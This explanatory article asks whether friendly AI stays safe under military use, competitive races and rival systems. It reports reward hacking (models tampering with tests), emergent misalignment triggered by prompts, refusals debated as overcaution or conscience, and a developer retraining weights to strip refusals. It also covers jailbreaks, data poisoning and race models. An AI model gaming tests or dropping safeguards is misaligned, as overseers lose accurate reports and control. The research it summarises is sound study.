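# Can friendly AI survive military and competitive pressure, and rivalry with other AI systems?

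## What is friendly AI, and what would it mean for its safety to survive rivals?

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence built to be benevolent and to stay so as it grows more capable. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a study from the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2002 post, he asked whether anyone could develop such an AI for military use without spoiling it. Two wider questions follow. One is whether races and military customers keep developers from building safe AI. The other is whether an AI that is safe on its own stays safe among rivals that attack, outcompete or threaten it.

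### Friendly AI and alignment

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by what a system does. The term covers "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI system at least able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He left the mechanism open, so a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. It also need not be personable, or even sentient, according to the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion.

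The definition doesn't ban all killing. Yudkowsky thought that most scenarios in which an AI kills a human would count as unFriendly, but he allowed for extenuating circumstances, such as when a doctor gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request. So the wording alone doesn't settle whether a weapon could be Friendly.

He was stricter about design. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such solutions might work for a while but would then fail completely. Designers should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. His slogan, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," meant that safety has to come from benevolence in the AI's own goals.

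Yudkowsky's glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses: the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. Most of the trouble with rivals is that an AI designed to be Friendly may no longer be Friendly. Yudkowsky used the term "failure of Friendliness" for a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to take unFriendly actions. The causes he listed were errors, such as a flaw in the AI's goals or a wrong belief about the outside world, but an enemy may also cause such a failure on purpose.

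Researchers today mostly say "alignment" instead of "friendly AI", a change that began around 2015, according to the Alignment Forum. An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers, or people at large, want it to pursue. The *AI alignment* entry on Arbital, an explanatory website, compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction and lists "Friendly AI" as another name for the same research problem.

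"Aligned" and "Friendly" are interchangeable for most purposes, but their meanings differ once there are enemies. An AI can be aligned with its developers without being aligned with people at large. A targeting system that does exactly what its army wants is aligned with that army, but whether it is Friendly depends on what it does to everyone else, including the people it targets.

### Safety properties and safety guarantees

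A safety property is a statement about what a system will or will not do, such as "it never attacks first". A safety guarantee is a safety property together with the evidence or proof for it and the conditions under which it holds.

Suppose engineers run a drone-control system through 10,000 simulated border incidents, with an officer able to veto every shot, and the system never fires first. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. The engineers therefore have a modest statistical guarantee that the system would fire first in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 incidents of that kind when an officer can veto every shot.

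Nearly everything in it depends on the phrase "of that kind". The arithmetic works only if incidents in service come from the same mix as the incidents in the simulator. Unlike weather, an enemy might study the simulator and pick the case that the engineers left out. The property also has no definite meaning until somebody defines what counts as an attack, including whether jamming a radar does.

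*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a general trade-off between how much a safety method covers and how much it can guarantee. A physical lock that cuts power to a gun can make it nearly certain that the gun won't fire, but it covers only that gun. Although training affects everything a model does, it proves very little about any particular act.

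### How a language model comes to behave safely

Most of the current systems at issue are large language models, programs that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights to produce text and, through connected tools, take actions. Developers train good behaviour into these models rather than coding it as a list of rules. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual order of the training stages.

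1. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection. The result is a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions. Developers can filter the collection beforehand to take out toxic passages and personal data.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers, while modern systems often use millions, many of them synthetic. For safety, developers include examples of refusals.
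3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

Some developers supplement the human rankings with a written "constitution", a fixed set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and the developers train it on the results. Before release, testers known as red teams try to provoke bad behaviour so that the developers can fix it.

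Safety and usefulness conflict in the third step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common way to combine them, a weighted sum R = αH + (1 − α)S, where H is the helpfulness score, S is the safety score, and developers typically set α between 0.6 and 0.8. Too much weight on safety produces a model that declines harmless requests, such as a request to discuss historical violence in a classroom.

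Some invented scores show the effect of changing α. Suppose that an answer helping with a dangerous request gets H = 1 and S = −4, and that a refusal gets H = 0 and S = 1. At α = 0.7 the dangerous answer earns −0.5 and the refusal 0.3, so training pushes towards refusal. At α = 0.9 the dangerous answer earns 0.5 and the refusal 0.1, so training pushes towards the dangerous answer. The switch comes at α = 5/6. A developer could therefore make a model dangerous without intending to, by giving helpfulness more weight, perhaps because customers complained about refusals.

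Training gives a model tendencies, often strong ones, that reflect the norms and biases of the people who ranked its responses. Unless developers constrain the process, reinforcement learning can also make the model's behaviour drift in ways they did not intend.

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard is anything that enforces a safety property. It can be in the trained weights, in filters around the model, in the terms of use, or with a human who must approve an action. Where a safeguard is located determines who can remove it.

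A safeguard in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Removing it takes some retraining, which anyone with the weights can attempt. Filters are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block any they flag as harmful. Whoever runs the service can switch the filters off immediately, without changing the model.

Terms of use depend on the developer's power to end the service or go to court, which it can use only if it finds out about a breach. Breaches are hard to detect when the customer works on classified networks. Human approval depends on a person with the time, information and courage to say no, and a commander in a hurry can skip the step.

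A real case can involve several of these at once. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the AI company Anthropic. The court relied on both refusals by Anthropic's model Claude and Anthropic's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

### One AI or several

A multipolar world has two or more AI systems of comparable power under different control. In a world with a single dominant AI, which writers on the subject often call a singleton, the question of surviving rivals largely disappears, and the outcome depends on whether that AI is safe.

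In 2001, Yudkowsky leaned towards a single AI. He imagined that each new superintelligence might become the operating system of its own community, with its own idea of Friendliness, but he expected this arrangement not to last. Most of the newcomers would be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor, and it could overrun everyone outside the defences of an existing superintelligence. If each new AI has an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none has appeared is about 37% after 100 AIs and 5% after 300. He thought a Friendly AI would probably respond by becoming a "Sysop", one underlying system that prevents coercion everywhere.

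The calculation assumes that the risk per AI never falls, and the conclusion also requires that existing AIs cannot stop a newcomer in time. Yudkowsky granted that offence might or might not beat defence at the limit of technology. He found little comfort in perfect defence, because it would also protect a cruel regime. He also recognised the opposite worry, that nobody should depend entirely on one entity or trust it with power. He treated the choice as a question of fact for the AI to work out, which leaves a major decision to the system whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

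His book makes the more practical point that as more projects share the lead, awareness of safety across the whole AI community matters more, because a careful front-runner no longer determines the outcome.

### What it takes for a safe choice to be stable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two developers, A and B, supply rival armies. Each can keep or drop a safeguard that slows its system down. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

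| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping its safeguard either way, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to drop their safeguards, although both developers would prefer the outcome where both keep them.

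If the reward for being the only one to drop the safeguard falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a buyer imposes a penalty, both keeping the safeguard becomes an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by dropping it alone. Both dropping it is still an equilibrium too, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. This change doesn't require either developer to become kinder. A safeguard can last among selfish rivals if keeping it is part of an equilibrium, but otherwise it will need goodwill or outside enforcement.

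### Three ways for safety to fail

An AI system may be unsafe before any opponent touches it. The developer may never build safety in, because a competitor is close behind and testing takes months, or may remove it later because a customer insists. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, written for the US Congress, describes the Anthropic dispute, which centres on limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A military customer may want this kind of safeguard removed. In both cases the pressure acts on people, who may give in to it openly by changing a contract or a training target.

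An opponent can also defeat a safeguard that is in place. They may find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, slip corrupted examples into its training data, feed false reports to the human who approves strikes, or steal the weights and retrain them. These failures differ from accidents because they are deliberate, and an opponent whose first attempt fails will try something else.

Things can also go badly even if every safeguard holds. Suppose two systems on opposite sides of a border are each built never to attack first but are free to answer an attack. A sensor on one side mistakes an exercise for a launch. That system fires in response to the apparent attack, and the other fires back. Nobody has removed or hacked the rule. The strategic situation drives the systems into conflict, because each side has reason to fear the other and little time to check.

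A safe system can also lose out to its rivals without being attacked by them. If it waits for human approval and a rival doesn't, it may be too slow in battle; if it refuses more requests, its customers may leave. Armies and buyers keep what wins, and this selection pressure can leave the system with less and less influence even though it remains safe. Testing the model by itself, however aggressively, won't reveal this, because nothing in the model has gone wrong.

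## Does building a friendly AI for military use damage it?

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Military Friendly AI*, argued that combat would not damage a Friendly AI but the people commanding it might. He posted the piece on 27 June 2002 to SL4, a mailing list for people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans. He would have preferred to call military development too dangerous to consider, and he said he had no intention of building military AI himself, but he found no grounds in his own theory for keeping AIs out of combat.

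He was agreeing with another member, Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp, a Texas company building a large store of commonsense facts called Cyc. Five weeks earlier, Reed (2002) had told the list about three projects for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, including one on counter-terrorism. He also described a network-security product that a strategic military facility already used, and sketched a path from Cyc to a "seed AI", an AI able to improve itself. At that point Cyc held over a million facts but had no goal-directed behaviour.

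### The argument of 2002

Yudkowsky argued that a researcher who thinks it right to join an army and shoot at other people can build a Friendly AI that advises a battlefield commander, or even controls a weapon, without "moral damage" to the AI. In his view, the researcher may be wrong about the war, as long as he is honest with the AI about it. An AI that fought in an unjust war while it was young should, on growing up, say "Oops" and get over it.

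Killing for apparently good reasons may corrupt a human, but Yudkowsky saw nothing in a Friendly AI that would respond the same way. His confidence came from the design he had described in a 2001 message, in which a Friendly AI should absorb the thinking humans use to develop and correct their highest goals, not just one person's goals at one moment. For such an AI, "this war is just" is a belief that came from a programmer, which it can later re-examine and drop.

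Yudkowsky then considered an odder case, in which the researcher tells the AI that the war is unjust but asks it to fight anyway, because the funding will let it grow up and save more lives than it took. The researcher also asks it not to second-guess his ethics yet. He wrote that only a very alien mind could go along with that and suffer no aftereffects, and that "An AI is that alien."

In his view, the AI is permanently damaged only if the researcher tells it something the researcher doesn't believe, or gives bad content or feedback to the mechanisms by which it corrects itself and grows morally. The unjust-war case doesn't fit this easily, because the researcher is honest but also asks the AI not to use its moral judgement. The post doesn't explain how long that can go on before it counts as bad feedback.

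Yudkowsky expected the real trouble to start when the AI began to disagree. He imagined his own institute selling small AIs that target advertisements, and a customer complaining that one of them refused to place cigarette ads. The institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because a young AI had found a mistake in its programmers' morals. An army whose AI refused to fight a certain war probably wouldn't celebrate. He suspected its researchers would override the AI and waste an opportunity. They would probably also offer rationalisations for the war, which could cripple the AI's development by undermining the parts of it that correct mistakes. If the AI saw through these and still refused, they might alter it directly to make it comply, which "would definitely break Friendliness development".

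Yudkowsky thought this could also happen outside the military, in a commercial project or wherever developers answer to a higher authority with other priorities.

His last example concerns two copies of one Friendly AI on opposite sides of a war. He strongly suspected that if the copies could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. He based this on the economist Robin Hanson's work on why rational agents who reason properly about their own and each other's reliability cannot agree to disagree. In an invented example, both copies start with even odds on which side is in the right. The copy serving side A has seen evidence that favours A by 4 to 1, and the copy serving side B has seen independent evidence that favours B by 2 to 1. If they can't communicate, the first is 80% confident that A is in the right and the second is 67% confident that B is, so both fight. If they pool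 their evidence, the odds become 4 to 2 in favour of A, so both are 67% confident in A and the copy serving B stops fighting.

This works only if the copies trust each other's reports and neither favours a side just because it is its own. A real enemy could jam the channel or forge the messages. But the example mainly shows a problem with the buyer, since an army that orders a weapon doesn't expect it to weigh the other side's case. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI was compatible with developing a "soldier of conscience", who would die rather than fight for the wrong side, but not with developing weapons. He didn't know whether anyone could explain that distinction to a general. If someone familiar with the military told him that nobody could, he would take it as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons funding.

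### Narrow training with broad effects

The self-correcting AI Yudkowsky imagined doesn't exist, but researchers can at least test whether training a language model to do a harmful job changes the rest of its behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that it can. They fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task.

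*Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on insecure code made about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. The standard test uses eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and other models judge the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies from question to question. They could predict some of the variation from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training, which suggests that the training partly works on tendencies the model already has.

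In one control experiment relevant to the 2002 argument, Betley's team kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The team suggested that the stated purpose gives an innocent reason for the insecure code, so the model has no reason to take on a malicious character.

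Dubiński and colleagues re-ran this control on GPT-4.1 and found that the protection was incomplete. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the same questions in classroom language, with a note that the request was for legitimate purposes only. One model, asked about men and women, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone wasn't the cause. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

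Even harmless training data can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some in a model trained on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none in a model trained on popular tastes. Reading a military dataset may therefore not be enough to judge whether it is safe.

### Telling the model that the conduct is allowed

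Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, such as by writing code that tampers with the tests instead of solving the problem. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other ways too. They also found that telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment, by 75 to 90% according to figures Dubiński and colleagues quote from the Anthropic work. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

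The method, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that permits or requests the unwanted conduct. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on Qwen 2 7B, a small model. Every programming answer in one of their training sets cheated by hard-coding the value that the visible test expected. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the trained model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before the training. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse.

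In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English, often in capitals. It had picked up the capitals because the instruction explained only the Spanish. The team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, and emergent misalignment almost disappeared.

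They think this works because the instruction makes the training answer less surprising. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the training answer. If a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.8 with it (invented figures), the instruction reduces the penalty from 4.6 to 0.22. With only two possible answers, training shifts the model's preference between them in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.20. The model can therefore fit the data without changing much, so less of the bad behaviour spreads to other situations.

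*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both of Anthropic's main results in a simple open-source setting: misalignment spreads from reward hacking, and inoculation prompting helps prevent this. It also tested whether training the model beforehand on synthetic documents that implant a belief would give the same protection. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but the misalignment spread anyway. On this evidence, a permission in the prompt protects better than a belief instilled beforehand.

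However, inoculated models can still misbehave when given instructions other than the one used in training. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, innocent instructions, such as one to be as truth-seeking as possible, brought back misaligned answers. In another experiment, they trained models on data that taught them to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, and inoculated them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But some often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because that instruction resembled the original despite having the opposite meaning.

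In an army, a comparable failure might occur if a model were trained on simulated killing "for an exercise" and then behaved badly when an officer announced that this was not an exercise. This example is a guess, but it shows that the trigger could be something ordinary.

Some training choices reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, misalignment under the original instruction was 21.6% if another model had written the answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. Anthropic's training used both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why its results were better. Dubiński's experiments were also small and used supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning.

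### How much of the 2002 claim survives

Betley's team trained models on insecure code, and Anthropic's trained them on cheating at programming tasks. Neither team trained a model on combat, so we can't predict from their results what a year of choosing targets would do to one. But the experiments do test the general idea behind Yudkowsky's argument, that the reason a developer gives for harmful work affects what the AI learns from it.

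The evidence supports that idea well. Identical insecure code produced broad misalignment in one experiment and almost none in another, when only the stated reason for the code differed. The case of the admittedly unjust war also has a rough parallel. When instructions described the assistant as evil, the models were likewise told that the conduct was bad and to do it anyway, and they generalised less from it.

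A false reason can protect a model in training as well as a true one if it fits the conduct, because the model has only the text in front of it. Betley's researchers wrote into their data that the work was for a class, and this protected the models even though the class was fictional. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI might learn to detect rationalisation in its programmers' words, but with present methods a commander could perhaps lie to a model about a war and still have it behave well elsewhere.

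Yudkowsky's confidence that combat carries no inherent danger also looks weaker. He dismissed the worry that an AI might "get a taste for attacking humans" because he thought the AI would be too alien for a human kind of corruption. In emergent misalignment, bad conduct in one job turns into hostility in unrelated conversations, though this isn't a taste for violence. Language models are less alien in this respect than his argument requires, because they learn from human writing, and MacDiarmid's team proposed that they pick up an association there between cheating and other kinds of bad behaviour.

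In two studies, further training reduced misalignment but did not fully remove it. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned GPT-4o models up to 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly vanished. Prompts that resembled the old coding task still produced them ten times as often, but the rate was only 0.41%, so the extra training mostly worked. Anthropic's result was more worrying for weapons. Safety training removed the misalignment in chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent, which is much closer to what a weapon controller does.

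Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his Friendly AI was supposed to correct itself, whereas in these experiments the researchers corrected the models. The results therefore count against applying his optimism to today's models, but they don't show whether it would be right for the design he had in mind.

A little evidence comes from a model with real military training. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, didn't fall significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because models with strong emergent misalignment do worse on that test. But some of Dubiński's models kept their scores even though they were misaligned when a trigger was present, and training a model on military documents is very different from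 having it decide whom to shoot.

### Should a military AI be able to refuse?

Yudkowsky wanted an army to welcome its AI's first refusal, whereas the company EdgeRunner AI wants to eliminate refusals. In the company's paper *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that a model "must not refuse" a soldier's legitimate question. They say that soldiers may need the answer quickly and in danger, that military action is violent by nature, and that people who defend against terrorists have to understand terrorist tactics.

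US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions for the study. The company's military model refused 96.7% of them, compared with 97.0% for the OpenAI model it started from, so training on 1.6 million military records barely changed this behaviour. The veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, a soldier who is refused an answer to a lawful question has a reasonable complaint.

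The refusals also varied more between models than one would expect if they were moral judgements. Among 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the veterans' questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. It is more likely that their developers trained them differently. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that had thought about a war and found it wrong, but a model that refuses nearly every question about violence hasn't made that judgement.

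An AI that thinks about whom it shoots can still get the facts wrong. In March 2001, Jimmy Wales, a member of the SL4 mailing list, imagined a machine gun that would time its shots to hit enemies and miss friends. James Rogers (2001) replied on the list that people often can't tell friend from enemy even at arm's length. The enemy may be wearing your uniform, or a fighter in civilian clothes may hide his gun as soon as the weapon turns towards him. A weapon that refuses to shoot civilians might then let him go. Opponents who learn what makes a weapon refuse to fire can also stage those conditions. Rogers expected humans to keep pulling the trigger.

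Another objection is political. A company that trains a model to refuse unjust wars gets a say in a decision that belongs to a government, and voters can't remove the company. Claude's refusals already figured in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Copies of one model are also likely to refuse together, so one mistake could stop a whole fleet running on that model at once, whereas in a human army some soldiers may refuse while others fight on.

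One argument for letting a military AI refuse orders is that the wrong person might give them. An obedient system would obey an officer staging a coup, or a thief who has stolen the weights, as readily as an elected government. Coups and massacres usually need the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, and obedient machines would remove that obstacle. Obedience might also harm the model itself. The emergent misalignment results suggest that if developers train a model to carry out acts it associates with malice, and give no reason that makes sense of them, the effects could spread to its other behavior.

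Whether letting a military AI refuse criminal orders does more good than harm depends largely on how rare those orders are and how often the system mistakes a proper order for one. If 1 order in 1,000 is criminal, and the system catches 90% of those but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, it will average 0.9 correct refusals and about 50 wrong ones per 1,000 orders. Preventing one crime would then have to outweigh about 55 wrongful refusals, some of which could get soldiers killed. If the system refuses only flagrantly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, it might catch just half of all criminal orders but wrongly refuse only 1 proper order in 2,000. It would then average about 0.5 correct refusals and 0.5 wrong ones per 1,000 orders.

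The figures are invented, but they favour an AI that refuses a few plainly criminal acts over one that judges whole wars. Many armies similarly require soldiers to refuse manifestly illegal orders but don't let them choose their country's wars. An AI that holds fire and calls a human after refusing is also much safer than one that acts against its commander. Such an AI would refuse less than Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience, who wouldn't fight for the wrong side at all.

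Even a narrow refusal restrains a commander only if the commander can't remove it. EdgeRunner AI had its model's weights and modified them. The share of the veterans' questions that the model answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that a military project might intervene directly in an AI that refused. FitzGerald and colleagues treat the remaining refusals as a defect and recommend deeper training to eliminate them.

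## Does a race make developers build less safe AI?

A competitor can push a developer to drop a safeguard without asking it to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, a close race between bitter rivals produces very unsafe AI. Later models reverse some of these results by changing one or two assumptions. AI companies' behavior in 2026 only partly fits the 2013 model.

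### A race in which safety costs speed

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

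A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

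The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |

At an enmity (e) of 0.5, for example, a leader who chose a safety level of 0.7 would lose, because the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.35 by accepting defeat but almost 0.5 by overtaking. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

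The nearest historical case is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. In 1942, some of its physicists feared that a bomb might set the atmosphere or the oceans on fire. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes Arthur Compton, a project leader, who wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running that risk. In the paper's model, this preference corresponds to an enmity of about 0. Compton later agreed to continue if the chance was below roughly three in a million. Polborn thinks nobody could have calculated the chance that exactly. The physicists tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, so the race with Germany can't be the only reason they accepted the risk.

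### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
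| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the average gap between the best two teams, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At enmity 0.5 with capabilities up to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

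More surprisingly, a team has a much stronger reason to cut safety when it knows a rival is just behind it than when it knows nothing about anyone's capability. Without that information, it can't tell whether a small cut would change the result. If capabilities range from 0 to μ, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But with n teams, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut adds ε to the risk with no benefit. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en).

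Taken at face value, this counts against publishing test scores or letting rivals see how far along a project is, but even in the 2013 model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but real developers know more than that. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities.

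### Luck and the systems that lose

In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the chance of winning as 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case, where m is infinite.

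Information can then do good as well as harm, because two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut more corners. In one example in the draft, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Whether AI development is that decisive depends on where progress comes from. If developers get ahead mainly by adding computing power to known methods, the one with the most computing power will probably stay ahead. If progress depends on finding a new idea, a developer who is behind may find it first. The case against openness is therefore stronger when progress comes from computing power than when it comes from new ideas.

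The 2013 model also leaves out any danger from the losers' AI systems. In the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues let the losers' carelessness add to the danger, and the risk rose for two reasons. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which are less careful. Each team also has less reason to be careful when part of the danger comes from another team's system. The draft's formula implies that when two bitter rivals know neither their own capability nor each other's, each may choose only half as much safety if the loser's carelessness adds as much to the danger as the winner's.

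In Polborn's model, a catastrophe happens if any system crosses an unknown threshold, so the least restrained AI sets the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than a rival is no safer and is less likely to win, so it loosens its restraints too. All players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the player who most wants to win. If all the others have dropped every restraint, the last player has no reason to keep its own.

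In his model, players accept less risk for the same gain in strength when there are more of them, which is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. If the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and a system's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, two players may keep loosening restraints until another 1% of strength would reduce everyone's chance of survival by 0.1%. With five players, the limit is 0.07%, and with ten it is 0.04%, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. A single developer would still be safer than any of these groups.

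The results differ because an extra rival has a different effect in each model. In the 2013 model, it shrinks the leader's margin. In Polborn's model, equally reckless players are equally strong, so there is no margin to shrink, and the rival mostly makes the prize harder to win. Merging five AI companies into two would therefore usually reduce the risk in the 2013 model and increase it in Polborn's. Polborn's result also requires the prize to be small compared with the catastrophe. If winning is worth more than avoiding a catastrophe, his formula makes three players riskier than two.

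### When a rival can wait

Teams in the 2013 model can't delay the race until they know more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022; published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI) models two states that can delay. In each period, a state may deploy the most powerful AI system it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge may grow in the meantime, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

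This means a closer race can be safer, whereas in the 2013 model a smaller lead is never safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to have a real chance, the laggard gambles on it, because otherwise it will probably lose. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger may fall. But a laggard that is very weak or doesn't much mind losing holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises if it catches up.

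Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety can make a disaster more likely if it persuades states to deploy a system that is still quite likely to fail. In one example, with enmity set at 0.3, both states can hold back from their most powerful version if each attempt to use it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy it at once and the total risk rises. Further improvements then lower the risk, since the states are deploying anyway.

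One thing doesn't change between the two models. More enmity never makes the race safer.

### Could the racers do better?

According to an abstract in an online catalogue, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in his unpublished paper *AI races* that AI companies are unlikely to race all the way to the bottom, because all of them have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

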